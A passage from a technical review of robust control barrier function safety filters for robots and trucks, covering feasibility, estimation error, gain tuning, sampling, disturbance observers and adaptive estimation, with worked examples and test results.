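A robot drives along a passage with 8 cm of clearance on each side, and the floor may carry it sideways at up to 0.2 m/s in either direction. Each wall has its own barrier constraint. In the middle of the passage, the right-hand wall limits the robot's speed to the right to 2 × 0.08 − 0.2 = −0.04 m/s, so the robot must move left at 0.04 m/s or more. The left-hand wall requires it to move right at 0.04 m/s or more, and because the robot cannot do both, the program has no solution.

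Moving off centre does not help, because it relaxes one constraint by as much as it tightens the other. Both constraints can be met only if the clearances add up to at least 20 cm, and here they add up to 16 cm.

The robot could nevertheless get through safely. Suppose it steers back towards the centre line at a speed (in m/s) of 2.5 times its offset (in metres). At a wall, it steers away at 0.2 m/s, which cancels the worst drift. The whole width of the passage therefore lies in the largest robust invariant set, and the uncertainty alone does not close the passage. If the filter's gain were 2.5 instead of 2, it would permit only this steering command.

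Several barrier functions have the control-sharing property if one command can satisfy all their constraints at once. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the property to systems with disturbances and proves that, for its own family of barrier functions and a suitable gain, a single command meets every constraint whatever the disturbance. For linear models without disturbances, Mousavi and colleagues use linear programs to check whether the safety and motor constraints are compatible throughout a region, and derive the smallest gain that makes them compatible.

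Motor limits can also leave the program without a solution, as they did when the wall robot could not reverse fast enough. An error proportional to the command makes this more likely, because the filter must command more than the correction it needs. To guarantee a correction c from a single motor, it must command c/(1 − θ). On the earlier conveyor belt, which runs towards the wall at 0.3 m/s, a filter with θ = 0.2 commands 0.375 m/s in reverse at the wall. If the motor's limit is 0.35 m/s, the program has no solution there, although a motor without this error could hold the robot in place by reversing at 0.3 m/s.

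The required order grows with θ, from twice the correction at θ = 0.5 to five times at θ = 0.8. At θ = 1 no order is large enough, because the actuator might not respond at all. Buch and colleagues therefore assume that θ is below 1, which means the actuator always delivers at least some fraction of what the filter orders.

The 2025 paper by Alan and colleagues extends the condition to errors that the motors cannot cancel directly. It allows the input-channel error to grow to d₀ + d₁‖u‖ and the error in other directions to Δ₀ + Δ₁‖u‖. If the commands have no limits, the robust program has a solution at every state provided that

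d₁ + Δ₁/ρ < 1

and that the machine's own motion satisfies the robust condition wherever L_g h is zero. Here ρ is a lower limit on how strongly the state responds to a command of unit length. When Δ₁ is zero, the inequality reduces to d₁ < 1, the same condition as for θ.

Their example is a child on a swing, modelled as a 30 kg mass 1.75 m from the pivot. The child pumps the swing by raising and lowering the mass by up to 20 per cent of that distance, and a motor has to keep the angle within 30°. The effect of a torque varies inversely with the square of the distance, so a 20 per cent change in distance alters it by roughly 40 per cent. This gives d₁ = 0.4, well below 1, but d₀ is 310 N·m, more than the 257 N·m that gravity exerts on the stationary child at 30°. Even when the barrier condition only just holds with no torque according to the model, the margin makes the filter command about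 520 N·m, which is 310 divided by 0.6. The simulated swing stayed safe, but its motor had no torque limit.

The requirement at states where L_g h is zero can fail even with unlimited motor torque. In the pendulum example with σ = p‖∇h‖, one such state lies on the edge of the ellipse, where the pendulum leans 0.29 radians to one side and is swinging back at 0.29 radians per second. Neither the motor nor the unknown force has any immediate effect on h there. With the published parameters, h rises at a rate of 2, so the pendulum is already moving into the safe set. But the margin requires a rate of at least 6.9, and no torque can increase the rate at that state.

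Feasibility often remains an assumption. Nguyen and Sreenath assume it for programs with additional constraints, and Cohen, Belta and Tron leave it to future work.

### Errors in the state estimate

If a range sensor may be wrong by up to 5 cm in either direction, the wall robot can avoid a collision by subtracting 5 cm from every reading. Its speed limit is then 2(ĥ − 0.05), where ĥ is the measured distance in metres. The robot stops at the wall if the sensor reads 5 cm too long, 5 cm from the wall if the reading is right, and 10 cm from the wall if the sensor reads 5 cm too short.

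In some machines, a wrong state estimate changes several terms of the barrier condition. An older method, the measurement-robust control barrier function, bounds each change separately with a Lipschitz constant, which is the most a quantity can change per unit change in the state. The method multiplies the constant for L_g h by ‖u‖, adds the other constants, and multiplies the sum by the size of the estimation error to get the margin. This margin covers the worst change in every term at the same time, even if no single state produces all of them.

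*A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (Tan, Nanayakkara et al., 2026) gives an example in which this difference determines whether the program has a solution. The state x is a single number between 0.95 and 1.05, and the safe set ends at 1. At x = 0.95, the barrier condition holds with a margin of 0.46, and each unit of u reduces this margin by 0.19. At x = 1.05, the condition falls short by 0.10, but each unit of u adds 0.22. A command of u = 2 satisfies the condition for every x in the range. A method that treats the margin and the effect of u independently must also allow for a state where the condition falls short by 0.10 and increasing u makes it worse. No such state exists, but also guarding against it rules out every command.

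Tan and colleagues treat the terms of the barrier condition jointly. For every state that the estimate allows, they plot the coefficient of the command u against the remaining terms. They prove that replacing the resulting set with its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains it, does not change which commands are safe. Enclosing the hull in a polygon gives a quadratic program, while an ellipsoid gives a semidefinite program, which takes more computation. The only added conservatism comes from the gap between the hull and the enclosing shape.

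The paper's simulation used a 16-sided polygon and had a position and a velocity as its state. With the older margin, the program had no solution once the estimation error exceeded 0.1, while the new filter kept h non-negative at every error tested. The paper does not prove that the new filter's program will always have a solution as the system moves.

A different approach needs no error bound to build the filter. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, use a fixed margin such as

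σ = γ₁‖L_g h‖ + γ₂‖L_g h‖²

A filter with a wrong state estimate issues the command for a different state, so the estimation error acts like an error in the command. If the command error is at most γ₁, the safety guarantee still holds for the original safe set. If the error is larger, the guarantee holds for an enlarged set, which grows more slowly with the error when γ₂ is larger. The margin is zero where L_g h is zero, so without motor limits, the optimization program with the margin has a solution whenever the program without it does.

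The designer still needs an error bound to know which guarantee applies, and overestimating it takes away usable space. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot in a corridor 2 m wide, with a target path that weaved from side to side and crossed both walls. They corrupted the state estimate so that the robot appeared to be further inside the safe set than it was. At an error level of 0.1, an ordinary filter let the robot leave the corridor. With γ₁ and γ₂ both set to 2, the robot was safe at that level, but it stayed near the centre line and barely followed the path.

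Raising the constants does not always improve safety. A large margin makes the command change sharply with the state, so the same estimation error produces a larger command error. Past some point, raising the constants further reduces the estimation error the filter can tolerate. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest starting with small values and increasing them gradually.

The uncertain state may also belong to an obstacle. Matias and Silvestre (2026), in *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions*, compute a set for each moving obstacle that is certain to contain it, project the set forward to the next measurement and turn the result into a barrier function. The robot has to avoid the whole set, so it cannot use the parts that the obstacle does not occupy.

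### Assuming a smaller error

The designer can recover some of this space by choosing a smaller p̂. In the wall example, lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 m/s frees 5 cm of floor. It also opens the passage, because the clearances there need to add up to only 10 cm. If the floor never moves faster than 0.1 m/s, these gains don't reduce safety.

If the floor can move at 0.2 m/s, the robot hits the wall at 0.1 m/s. By the formula for h*, overestimating the drift by 0.1 m/s and underestimating it by the same amount both shift the stopping point by 5 cm, but the consequences are very different when the boundary is a solid wall. A smaller p̂ therefore helps only if the smaller bound holds.

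*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) defines a "barrier loss" for filters that work in discrete time steps. The loss measures how much the mismatch between model and machine affects the barrier condition at each step. The true condition holds whenever the loss is no larger than the margin, so a designer who wants a smaller margin needs evidence that the loss will not exceed it. A month of records from a level floor provides little evidence about the loss on a ramp. Observers and learned models can supply better evidence while the machine runs.

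A designer can sometimes recover space without changing the assumed error. The input-channel formula makes this possible for the pendulum. In the state where the general margin left the program without a solution, the input-channel margin is zero, and any torque satisfies the constraint.

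## Tuning the gain and the shape of the margin

The gain α and the way the margin σ varies with distance from the boundary determine how much room the filter gives up for a given error bound. A designer can change both without knowing more about the error.

### What a higher gain buys

With a higher gain, the filter lets the robot get closer before slowing it, then brakes it harder. In the wall example with a floor that may move at up to 0.2 m/s, the speed limit is αh − 0.2. Raising the gain from 2 to 4 halves the distance at which the filter starts to slow a robot approaching at 1 m/s, from 60 cm to 30 cm. It also halves the gap the filter leaves on a still floor, from 10 cm to 5 cm.

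The higher gain also lets the robot use the passage that leaves 8 cm of clearance on each side. In the middle, the constraint for each wall allows the robot to approach that wall at up to 4 × 0.08 − 0.2 = 0.12 m/s. With the lower gain, the constraints conflicted because they required the robot to move away from both walls at once.

The safety theorem holds at any gain, but the wall example treats the command as a velocity that the robot can change instantly, whereas a real robot needs time to brake. A robot following the speed limit decelerates at α times its current speed. From 1 m/s, that is 2 m/s² with a gain of 2 and 4 m/s² with a gain of 4. If the robot can brake at no more than 2 m/s², it cannot slow down as quickly as the higher gain requires.

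A linear gain also brakes inefficiently, because it makes the robot brake hardest at the start and then progressively less. With no allowance for drift, a gain of 2 starts slowing the robot at 50 cm, although constant braking at 2 m/s² would stop it in 25 cm. The curved gain α(h) = √(2bh), where b is the available deceleration, reproduces constant braking, so the robot can start slowing at 25 cm. However, its slope is infinite at the boundary, so a small error in the measured distance there has a large effect on the command. At one millimetre from the wall, it permits 6 cm/s, about thirty times as much as the linear gain.

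Outside the safe set, a higher gain is stricter because it requires a faster return. Zhao and colleagues associate large gains with fast convergence and small gains with weak enforcement, which is true outside the set but not inside it. A fast return may also be impossible. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022), the source of the previous section's inverted pendulum, keeps the pendulum's gain at or below 2 per second. Above that value, some states outside the safe set have no torque that satisfies the barrier condition.

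Delay also limits the gain α. If the wall robot acts on a distance reading that is τ seconds old, it will overshoot the wall unless ατ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, by a standard result for delay equations. The delay can therefore be at most 0.18 seconds with a gain of 2 and 0.09 seconds with a gain of 4.

### Sampling and chattering

If a digital filter holds each command for T seconds, the wall robot is safe only if its gain α is at most 1/T. With a gain of 4 and an update every 0.4 seconds, a robot 10 cm from the wall gets a command of 0.4 m/s and would travel 16 cm before the next update. At the highest safe gain, a robot that allows for a drift of p̂ stops p̂T short of the wall on a still floor, which is the distance the floor might move during one hold. With ten updates a second and p̂ = 0.2 m/s, that is 2 cm, but a robot moving at 1 m/s would have to brake at 10 m/s².

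In most machines, ḣ changes between updates even though the command does not. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, handle this with the condition

ḣ ≥ −(γ/T)h + ½Tη

which the filter checks only at the updates. Here γ is a constant between 0 and 1, and η is the fastest rate at which ḣ could fall during the hold. For the wall robot η is zero, so only the limit αT ≤ 1 remains. For other machines, the extra term can close off a strip inside the boundary. Its depth, measured in h, is T²η/(2γ), so halving the update period reduces it to a quarter. Older conditions require the continuous-time inequality to hold at every moment between updates, and their strips shrink only in proportion to T.

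Breeden and colleagues compared the conditions on a simulated wheeled robot that updated its command every 0.1 seconds. With an existing condition, even the best gain left a strip about 10⁴² units deep. Two refinements of the same idea reduced this to about 0.5, and the new condition reduced it to 0.013. The robot could drive through a corridor 0.3 units wide only under the new condition.

The existing condition does so badly because it combines several worst cases. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) reports a similar problem with its guaranteed safe update period, because the proof assumes that the state moves away from its last measured value as fast as possible. In practice, a filter that updates less often than the proof allows may still be safe.

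Fast updates do not help much at states where L_g h is zero, meaning the command has no immediate effect on h. The filter passes any command there. Near such a state ‖L_g h‖ is tiny, and the filter may make a very large correction because the size of the correction is the shortfall divided by ‖L_g h‖. It holds that correction until the next update, by which time the state has overshot. The command then jumps back and forth, or chatters.

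*Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this effect on a drone moving only up and down. The safe set was an ellipse in height and vertical speed, so L_g h was zero whenever the drone hovered. In a simulation with 1,000 updates a second, the nominal command was a constant −0.1, but the filtered command swung between −3.20 and 2.04 and the state left the safe set. On a real 33-gram drone with about six updates a second, the nominal thrust was 5 per cent below hovering thrust, but the filtered thrust swung between 14 per cent below hovering thrust and 37 per cent above it, and the drone also left the safe set.

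They tested three remedies:

- Near the problem states, the filter can favour a known safe command, in this case hovering. The drone then stayed in the safe set, and its thrust varied by no more than 2 per cent of its weight while it chattered. This works only if the designer has a safe backup controller.
- Rotating the ellipse by 30° moved the problem states to where the nominal command was harmless, and the chattering stopped. The designer must check that the rotated function is still a valid barrier function.
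- Replacing the ellipse with five straight-edged constraints removed the problem states altogether. It also gave up a large part of the original safe set.

The pendulum helps explain why rotation works. Its ellipse is tilted, so the torque has no immediate effect on h only when the pendulum is upright and still or is already swinging back towards upright. Alan and colleagues show that the same ellipse without the tilt is not a valid barrier function, because the torque would have no immediate effect on h when the pendulum is leaning and motionless at the edge of the set.

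### Input-to-state safety

Input-to-state safety accepts a limited breach of the safe set. With its margin σ = ‖∇h‖²/ε and an error of length at most p, the true rate of change satisfies

ḣ ≥ −α(h) + ‖∇h‖²/ε − p‖∇h‖

Completing the square shows that the last two terms never add up to less than −εp²/4. So if the system starts in the safe set, h cannot fall below the value h* at which α(h*) = −εp²/4. If the disturbance is larger than expected, the possible breach grows by a known amount. If no breach is acceptable, the designer can move the boundary inwards to compensate.

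A smaller ε gives a smaller breach but a larger margin. When ε is constant, the wall robot carries the same margin in the middle of the room as at the wall, where alone it needs it. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, therefore let ε vary with h:

σ = ‖∇h‖²/ε(h), with ε(h) = ε₀e^(λh)

For errors that enter through the input channel, the formula uses L_g h in place of ∇h. The proof requires that ε never decrease as h increases. The margin is then largest near the boundary and shrinks deeper inside the safe set, at a rate set by λ.

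For the wall robot, take α = 2, p = 0.2 and ε(h) = 5e^(10h). The gradient has length 1, so the margin is 0.2e^(−10h) and the speed limit is

u ≤ 2h − 0.2e^(−10h)

At the wall, the margin is still 0.2, which exactly cancels the worst drift. On a still floor, the robot stops where 2h = 0.2e^(−10h), about 5.7 cm from the wall instead of 10 cm. It starts slowing from 1 m/s at 50 cm instead of 60 cm. It can also get through the narrow passage without a higher gain.

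The drawback is that the speed limit now changes more steeply with distance near the wall, where its slope is 4, the same as with a constant margin and a gain of 4. The table compares four settings, all of which keep the robot safe on a floor moving at up to 0.2 m/s if the distance reading is exact and the updates are fast enough. The last column shows how fast the robot would hit the wall if the floor moved at 0.2 m/s and the sensor read 5 cm too long.

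| Speed limit | Stops short by (still floor) | Hardest braking from 1 m/s | Longest safe hold | Impact speed with sensor error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2h − 0.2 | 10 cm | 2 m/s² | 0.5 s | 0.10 m/s |
| 4h − 0.2 | 5 cm | 4 m/s² | 0.25 s | 0.20 m/s |
| 2h − 0.2e^(−10h) | 5.7 cm | 2 m/s² | 0.25 s | 0.18 m/s |
| 2h − 0.2e^(−50h) | 2.7 cm | 2 m/s² | 0.08 s | 0.28 m/s |

Shaping the margin is a better tradeoff than doubling the gain because it frees nearly as much floor space without harder braking. But every setting that lets the robot stop closer to the wall also tolerates less delay and less sensor error. This lower tolerance does no harm if the robot's updates are fast enough and its sensor is accurate enough. Otherwise, using the extra space risks a collision.

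### Tests on a truck

Alan and colleagues first tried the tunable margin in 2021 on a simulated heavy truck following another vehicle. They designed the controller for a truck that accelerates exactly as commanded, then tested it on a detailed model that included the delayed responses of the engine, gearbox, tyres and brakes. The barrier function was the gap between the vehicles minus a minimum safe gap that depended on both speeds. In the test, the vehicle ahead made an emergency stop from 15 m/s, braking at up to 8 m/s².

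Without a margin, the truck avoided a crash but broke the minimum gap. It also broke the minimum gap with a constant ε of 2.5. With a constant ε of 1.5, it kept the minimum gap but followed farther behind even at constant speed, which Alan and colleagues note would probably invite other drivers to cut in. With ε₀ = e^(−5) and λ = 0.5, the truck kept the minimum gap without following so far behind.

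These values make the margin steep. When h is below about 6.6 m, the margin term alone requires more than the truck's maximum braking of 6 m/s², and at h = 0 it requires more than 160 m/s². The proof assumes that the brakes can deliver any commanded deceleration, so it does not cover this truck near the boundary.

In the 2022 paper, Alan and colleagues tested the method on an International ProStar+, a truck from the heaviest American weight class, driven without a trailer. A person steered while the controller handled the engine and brakes. They replayed recorded data from a vehicle braking hard from 16 m/s, so the manoeuvre was the same in every run. At that speed the minimum safe gap was 21.5 m, and the nominal controller aimed for 25 m.

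An ordinary barrier function filter had kept h above zero in simulation, but it failed consistently on the road. The truck responded late, and its acceleration differed from the command by up to about 4 m/s². Alan and colleagues treated this difference as a disturbance of at most 4.5 m/s² instead of modelling the engine and brakes. They kept the gain at 0.1 per second and tested nine margin settings, with three runs each. In the table, λ = 0 means ε is constant.

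| ε₀ | λ | Guaranteed lowest h | Measured lowest h | Extra following distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.50 m | 22.09 m | 25.43 m |
| 3 | 0 | −151.88 m | 2.99 m | 6.19 m |
| 4 | 0 | −202.50 m | 1.02 m | 4.69 m |
| 5 | 0 | −253.13 m | −0.45 m | 3.54 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.38 m | 0.35 m | 4.70 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.80 m | −1.27 m | 2.22 m |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.01 m | 0.78 m | 4.34 m |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | −5.64 m | −1.03 m | 2.22 m |
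| 1.0 | 0.25 | −7.59 m | −0.86 m | 3.07 m |

The tunable margin greatly improved the guarantee. With a constant ε of 4, the theorem allows h to fall to −202.5 m, which is meaningless for a truck following at 25 m. With ε₀ = 0.8 and λ = 0.25, the truck behaved almost identically, but the guaranteed lower bound on h rose to −7 m. The setting with the strongest guarantee in the table had the lowest measured h, and even that guarantee does not rule out a collision. The minimum gap between stationary vehicles is 2 m, so the truck would hit the vehicle ahead if h fell below −2 m at a standstill.

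The saving in distance was much smaller. Every setting that kept h above zero added at least 4.3 m to the following distance. Among these settings, the best tunable margin added 35 cm less than the best constant one, but with only three runs per setting, a difference of that size means little. The truck's slow response added about 4 m to the following distance however Alan and colleagues shaped the margin.

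*Experimental Validation of a Safe Controller Integration Scheme for Connected Automated Trucks* (Alan, He and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a safety filter reduced energy savings in a further series of truck tests. The filter combined a cruise controller that saves energy on hills with a cautious car-following controller by applying the lower of their two commanded accelerations, without a tunable margin. In tests with recorded traffic data on a 3 km track, the energy-saving controller alone used 23 per cent less energy than the car-following controller, and the filtered combination used 18 per cent less. With a real vehicle ahead, the savings were 25 and 18 per cent. The filter therefore reduced the savings by 5 to 7 percentage points. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because the energy-saving controller ignored traffic and a truck behind a stopping car has to stop. Alan and colleagues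 also drove the truck in ordinary traffic on an interstate highway, again without a safety violation.

### Gains that change during operation

When the command acts on acceleration, the filter needs more than one gain. For a robot braking before a wall, a first gain α₁ limits the speed to α₁h, and a second gain α₂ limits how quickly the robot approaches that limit. Together they give the earlier condition ḧ ≥ −a₁h − a₂ḣ, with a₁ = α₁α₂ and a₂ = α₁ + α₂.

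The first gain changes the safe set, because the set now excludes a robot above the speed limit. Following the limit takes a deceleration of α₁ times the speed, so with brakes of 2 m/s² and a top speed of 2 m/s, α₁ can be at most 1. With α₁ fixed at 1, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s must stay 50 cm from the wall, though it could stop in about 6 cm. A gain of 4 would safely let it come within 12.5 cm at that speed, but would be dangerous at 2 m/s.

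One remedy is to change the gains as the robot moves. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2025) does this without requiring any one set of gains to work at every state. Gains are "locally validated" if the current state lies inside the safe set they define and the filter can keep it there over a short prediction period. The paper proves that the robot stays safe indefinitely if the filter always switches to newly validated gains before this period ends. The proof assumes that suitable gains exist at every update, which the method does not ensure.

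Simulating every candidate on board would take too long, so a group of neural networks predicts each one's risk and progress. The system discards candidates on which the networks disagree too much, since disagreement suggests a situation unlike the training data. It also discards those whose predicted risk is too high, then picks the remaining candidate with the best predicted progress. In simulations of ground vehicles and several kinds of aircraft, Kim and colleagues found that the method reduced the conservatism of fixed gains and failed less often than aggressive fixed gains or earlier learned methods. Collisions and infeasibility were rare but still occurred, which a worst-case guarantee should rule out.

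Kim and colleagues used the networks to evaluate candidate gains instead of choosing the gains directly, because several earlier methods had trained a network to output a single set of gains with no indication of how reliable it was. An overconfident network can do more harm than a conservative fixed gain, since a bad choice changes which commands the filter permits.

Other recent methods simplify the tuning. *TTCBF* (2026) uses a single gain regardless of how many times h must be differentiated before the command appears, and a variant optimises that gain during operation. In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (2026), Zhao, Lee and colleagues attribute some conservatism to adding a filter with fixed, hand-tuned gains to a controller trained without it. They train the controller and the gains together and build the safety constraints into the network, so the controller doesn't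 need to solve a quadratic program while running. The designer must still supply a valid barrier function.

Zhao and colleagues conclude in their 2025 review that tuning cannot fully resolve infeasibility when several barrier functions or motor limits conflict. Raising the gain does not relax the constraint at the boundary, where the margin must still cover the worst error the designer allows for. If the motors cannot supply the correction this margin requires, the designer needs stronger motors, a different safe set or a smaller error bound.

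## Estimating the model error instead of assuming the worst

A robot can often measure the error that its filter guards against. If the wall robot commands 0.5 m/s and the distance to the wall shrinks at 0.6 m/s, the floor is probably adding 0.1 m/s. The filter can cancel this estimated drift and keep a margin only for possible error in the estimate.

In the earlier notation, e is the effect of the model error on ḣ. Suppose ê is an estimate of e that is never off by more than Δ. The filter then enforces

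L_f h + L_g h·u + ê − Δ ≥ −α(h)

Since e is at least ê − Δ, the true ḣ is at least −α(h), and the safety guarantee holds. The margin σ is now Δ − ê, which can be negative. For example, if the floor carries the robot away from the wall, the filter lets the robot drive faster towards the wall.

Suppose the floor carries the robot towards the wall at a speed d, and the estimate d̂ is good to 0.05 m/s. With a gain of 2, the speed limit is

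u ≤ 2h − d̂ − 0.05

The robot comes to rest where h = (0.05 + d̂ − d)/2, which is 2.5 cm from the wall if the estimate is exact and never more than 5 cm. On a still floor, the worst-case filter that allowed for 0.2 m/s stopped the robot 10 cm from the wall. The robot can now also get through the narrow passage, because the clearances on its two sides need to add up to only 5 cm instead of 20 cm.

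The robot is safe only if Δ is correct. To get Δ, the designer must assume something about the error other than its size, such as how fast it changes or what causes it.

### How a disturbance observer works

A disturbance observer compares the measured motion with the model's prediction and attributes the difference to the error. In 2025, Alan and colleagues applied one directly to h. The observer stores one extra number, ζ, and computes

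ê = kh − ζ, with ζ̇ = k(L_f h + L_g h·u + ê)

where k is the observer gain. The true rate of change of h is L_f h + L_g h·u + e. Differentiating the formula for ê and substituting gives

dê/dt = k(e − ê)

The estimate therefore moves towards the true error at a speed proportional to the gap between them. If the error keeps changing at a rate L, the gap settles at L/k, because at that point the estimate moves exactly as fast as the error does. For an error that changes at a rate of at most L, the bound at time t is

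Δ(t) = L/k + (E₀ − L/k)·exp(−kt)

where E₀ is the largest possible error when the observer starts from an estimate of zero.

Suppose the moving floor takes at least 0.2 seconds to go from rest to 0.2 m/s, so L is 1 m/s². With k = 20 per second, L/k is 0.05 m/s. At switch-on, the observer has no information, so the filter needs the full margin of 0.2 m/s. The margin falls to 0.07 m/s after 0.1 seconds and to 0.053 m/s after 0.2 seconds.

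Instead of always allowing for the largest error, the method assumes a limit on how fast the error changes. A conveyor belt that starts abruptly breaks this limit. If the belt jumps from rest to 0.2 m/s, the estimate takes about 0.07 seconds to get back within 0.05 m/s of the true value. A robot waiting 2.5 cm from the wall drifts 8 mm closer in that time, so it happens to stay safe, but a jump to 0.7 m/s would push it into the wall.

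When the error depends on the command, L also depends on how fast the command changes, so an abrupt correction by the filter can make the error change faster than the designer assumed. Alan and colleagues estimated L from simulations of a different filter on the same machine. Das and Burdick (2024), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions using Uncertainty Estimation with Application to Mobile Robots*, likewise took the bounds for one of their examples from many simulated scenarios. Such bounds may not hold in conditions the simulations left out.

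Das and Burdick also tested an observer on hardware. They drove a tracked robot on a 25° slope with patches of carpet, which made one track grip better than the other. The filter's model did not include slipping, and the nominal controller steered the robot across the boundary of the safe set. An ordinary barrier function filter let the robot leave the set, while the filter with the observer kept it inside.

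Das and Burdick assumed an error of up to 1.5, in units that combine metres and radians per second, and a rate of change of up to 0.5 per second. Under these assumptions, the observer reduces the filter's margin from the worst-case 1.5 m/s to about 0.2 m/s, leaving out sensor noise. Because the robot's top speed was 0.5 m/s and the filter's gain was 1, a worst-case filter would have permitted no command within a metre of the boundary.

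Some model errors affect a lower derivative of h than the command does. For example, if a robot controls its braking force and the floor moves, the floor's motion changes ḣ at once, but the brakes only change ḧ. The filter then has to allow for the error's rate of change as well as its size. Das and Burdick extend their method to errors that appear one derivative earlier than the command. In their simulation of a motor that turns a load through a spring, their filter kept the system in the safe set, while an ordinary filter and an existing robust filter that did not account for this kind of error let it leave.

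### Limits on the observer gain

On paper, a higher observer gain makes Δ as small as the designer likes. In practice, noise and delay limit the gain.

Das and Burdick treat sensor noise as an error of at most s in the rate of change that the observer predicts. With a single gain k, their bound on the estimation error settles at L/k + s, so raising the gain shrinks only the L/k term. Noise in the measured distance does more harm because ê contains the term kh, so a jump in the reading immediately changes the estimate by k times the size of the jump.

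Delay causes errors in the observer's estimate because the observer treats the latest command as already taking effect. If the motors respond late, it counts the missing motion as a disturbance and corrects for it, then counts the late response to that correction as another disturbance. Alan and colleagues note that a high observer gain can make a system with input delay unstable. The table shows the size of this effect for the wall robot with a filter gain of 2 and L = 1 m/s². The last column gives the delay at which the robot's oscillations begin to grow while the filter is active.

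| Observer gain k | Remaining margin | Stops short by (steady floor) | Shift in estimate from a 1 mm reading error | Delay that causes growing oscillations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per second | 0.1 m/s | 5 cm | 0.01 m/s | 0.12 s |
| 20 per second | 0.05 m/s | 2.5 cm | 0.02 m/s | 0.067 s |
| 40 per second | 0.025 m/s | 1.3 cm | 0.04 m/s | 0.036 s |
| 100 per second | 0.01 m/s | 0.5 cm | 0.1 m/s | 0.015 s |

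With no observer, the same filter tolerates a delay of 0.18 seconds without overshooting. At the highest gain in the table, a reading error of one millimetre shifts the estimate by ten times the margin meant to cover it.

One of Das and Burdick's guarantees requires the observer gain to exceed the filter gain α. A designer who raises α to recover space lost to conservatism may therefore need a faster observer, which tolerates less delay.

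Enlarging the guaranteed set can leave the robot with less space to use. Wang and Xu, in *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control Barrier Functions*, prove that their filter keeps the state in a set that expands as the estimate converges. The designer can bring this set as close to the full safe set as desired, for instance by raising a constant β, but β also multiplies part of the margin. For the wall robot with k = 20, a β of 1 can give a margin of 0.053 m/s, so the robot stops 2.6 cm short on a steady floor. The guaranteed set excludes only a strip 1.3 mm deep. Raising β to 10 with the other constants unchanged cuts this strip to 0.13 mm, but the margin grows to 0.27 m/s and the robot stops 13 cm short.

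Wang and Xu assume known bounds on the disturbance and its rate of change. If the designer does not know the rate exactly, they suggest dropping one term from the constraint, but the filter then guarantees only input-to-state safety.

### Comparing three filters with an oracle

Alan and colleagues reused their example of a child on a swing to measure how much an observer helps. The child pumps in a regular rhythm, at up to about one cycle per second, and the filters' model omits this pumping. The nominal controller applies no torque.

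They compared three designs:

- The worst-case filter uses the margin described earlier and makes no estimate.
- The observer filter cancels the estimated error and keeps a margin of Δ.
- The observer filter with a fading margin multiplies Δ by exp(−λh), the same factor that shaped the truck's margin.

All three filters kept the swing safe in the published simulations. To measure conservatism, Alan and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with an oracle filter, which is given the child's exact movement. Each run had a random starting state, amplitude and frequency. They recorded the state and the oracle's torque at every time step, calculated the torque each of the other filters would have commanded in the same state, and averaged the absolute difference from the oracle's torque. With this measure, they did not have to decide whether energy, comfort or something else mattered most.

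The worst-case filter's average deviation fell as its gain α rose, but levelled off at about 10 N·m. With an observer, the deviation was lowest at an intermediate α, and this minimum fell as the observer gain rose from 20 to 40 per second. The fading margin reduced it further, and larger values of λ reduced it more. The average includes time steps at which neither filter needed to act, so the deviations during corrections were larger than these averages.

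In one comparison, Alan and colleagues gave the worst-case filter a gain of 12, the filter with the fading margin a gain of 2 and the oracle a gain of 1.5. The three swings followed almost the same path in angle and angular velocity, but the worst-case filter needed considerably more torque. The fading-margin filter's torque stayed close to the oracle's.

The high gain explains how a filter with such a large margin could follow the same path. Well inside the safe set, αh is large enough to offset the margin, so the filter does not intervene. Near the boundary, αh approaches zero and little offsets the margin, so the filter has to make a large correction. Much of that correction is hard to see on the plot because of the swing's inertia. A torque of 100 N·m lasting a twentieth of a second changes the angular velocity by only about 0.05 radians per second, and the plot extends to 1.4 in each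 direction.

The wall robot shows the same effect. On a still floor, it stops 2.5 cm from the wall with either a worst-case filter that has a gain of 8 and a margin of 0.2 m/s, or an observer filter that has a gain of 2, a remaining margin of 0.05 m/s and an exact estimate. A map of where the robot went would look the same for both, but the filters brake differently. From 1 m/s, the worst-case filter starts braking at 8 m/s² when the robot is 15 cm from the wall, while the observer filter starts braking at 2 m/s² when it is 52.5 cm away.

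The comparison favours estimation in some respects. Alan and colleagues tuned each filter to match the oracle as closely as possible, which a designer without the true model could not do. They also assumed that the initial estimate of the error was accurate. The filters never controlled the swing in the 1,000 runs, so the average does not show how small differences in torque would have built up.

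The proof also covers only the highest of the four observer gains that Alan and colleagues simulated, which were 20, 25, 30 and 40 per second. For this swing, it guarantees that the filter always has a permitted command only if the gain exceeds four times L. They estimated L at about 8, so the gain must exceed about 32 per second.

### Identifying the unknown parameters

An observer tracks the error without identifying its cause. If the designer knows the form of the error, such as friction proportional to speed, the filter can instead estimate the unknown constants. Adaptive barrier functions use such estimates. They replace the permanent worst-case bound with the assumption that the equations are correct and the parameters do not change. The designer still needs an initial range for each parameter.

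Gutierrez and Hoagg write the machine as

ẋ = f(x) + φ(x)θ + g(x)u

where φ is known and θ is a list of unknown constants. At regular intervals, their method takes the measured change in the state and subtracts the change that f and g explain. The remainder equals θ multiplied by the integral of φ over the interval. A least-squares fit to the most recent intervals then updates the estimate of θ.

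The filter also needs a bound ν on the estimation error. ν starts as the greatest distance from the initial guess to any allowed θ. The error is unknown, but the method can compute from the data exactly how much its square changes at each update, and it lowers ν accordingly. The margin is ‖L_φ h‖ν, where L_φ h measures how strongly the parameters affect ḣ. Since ν never increases, neither does the margin at any given state.

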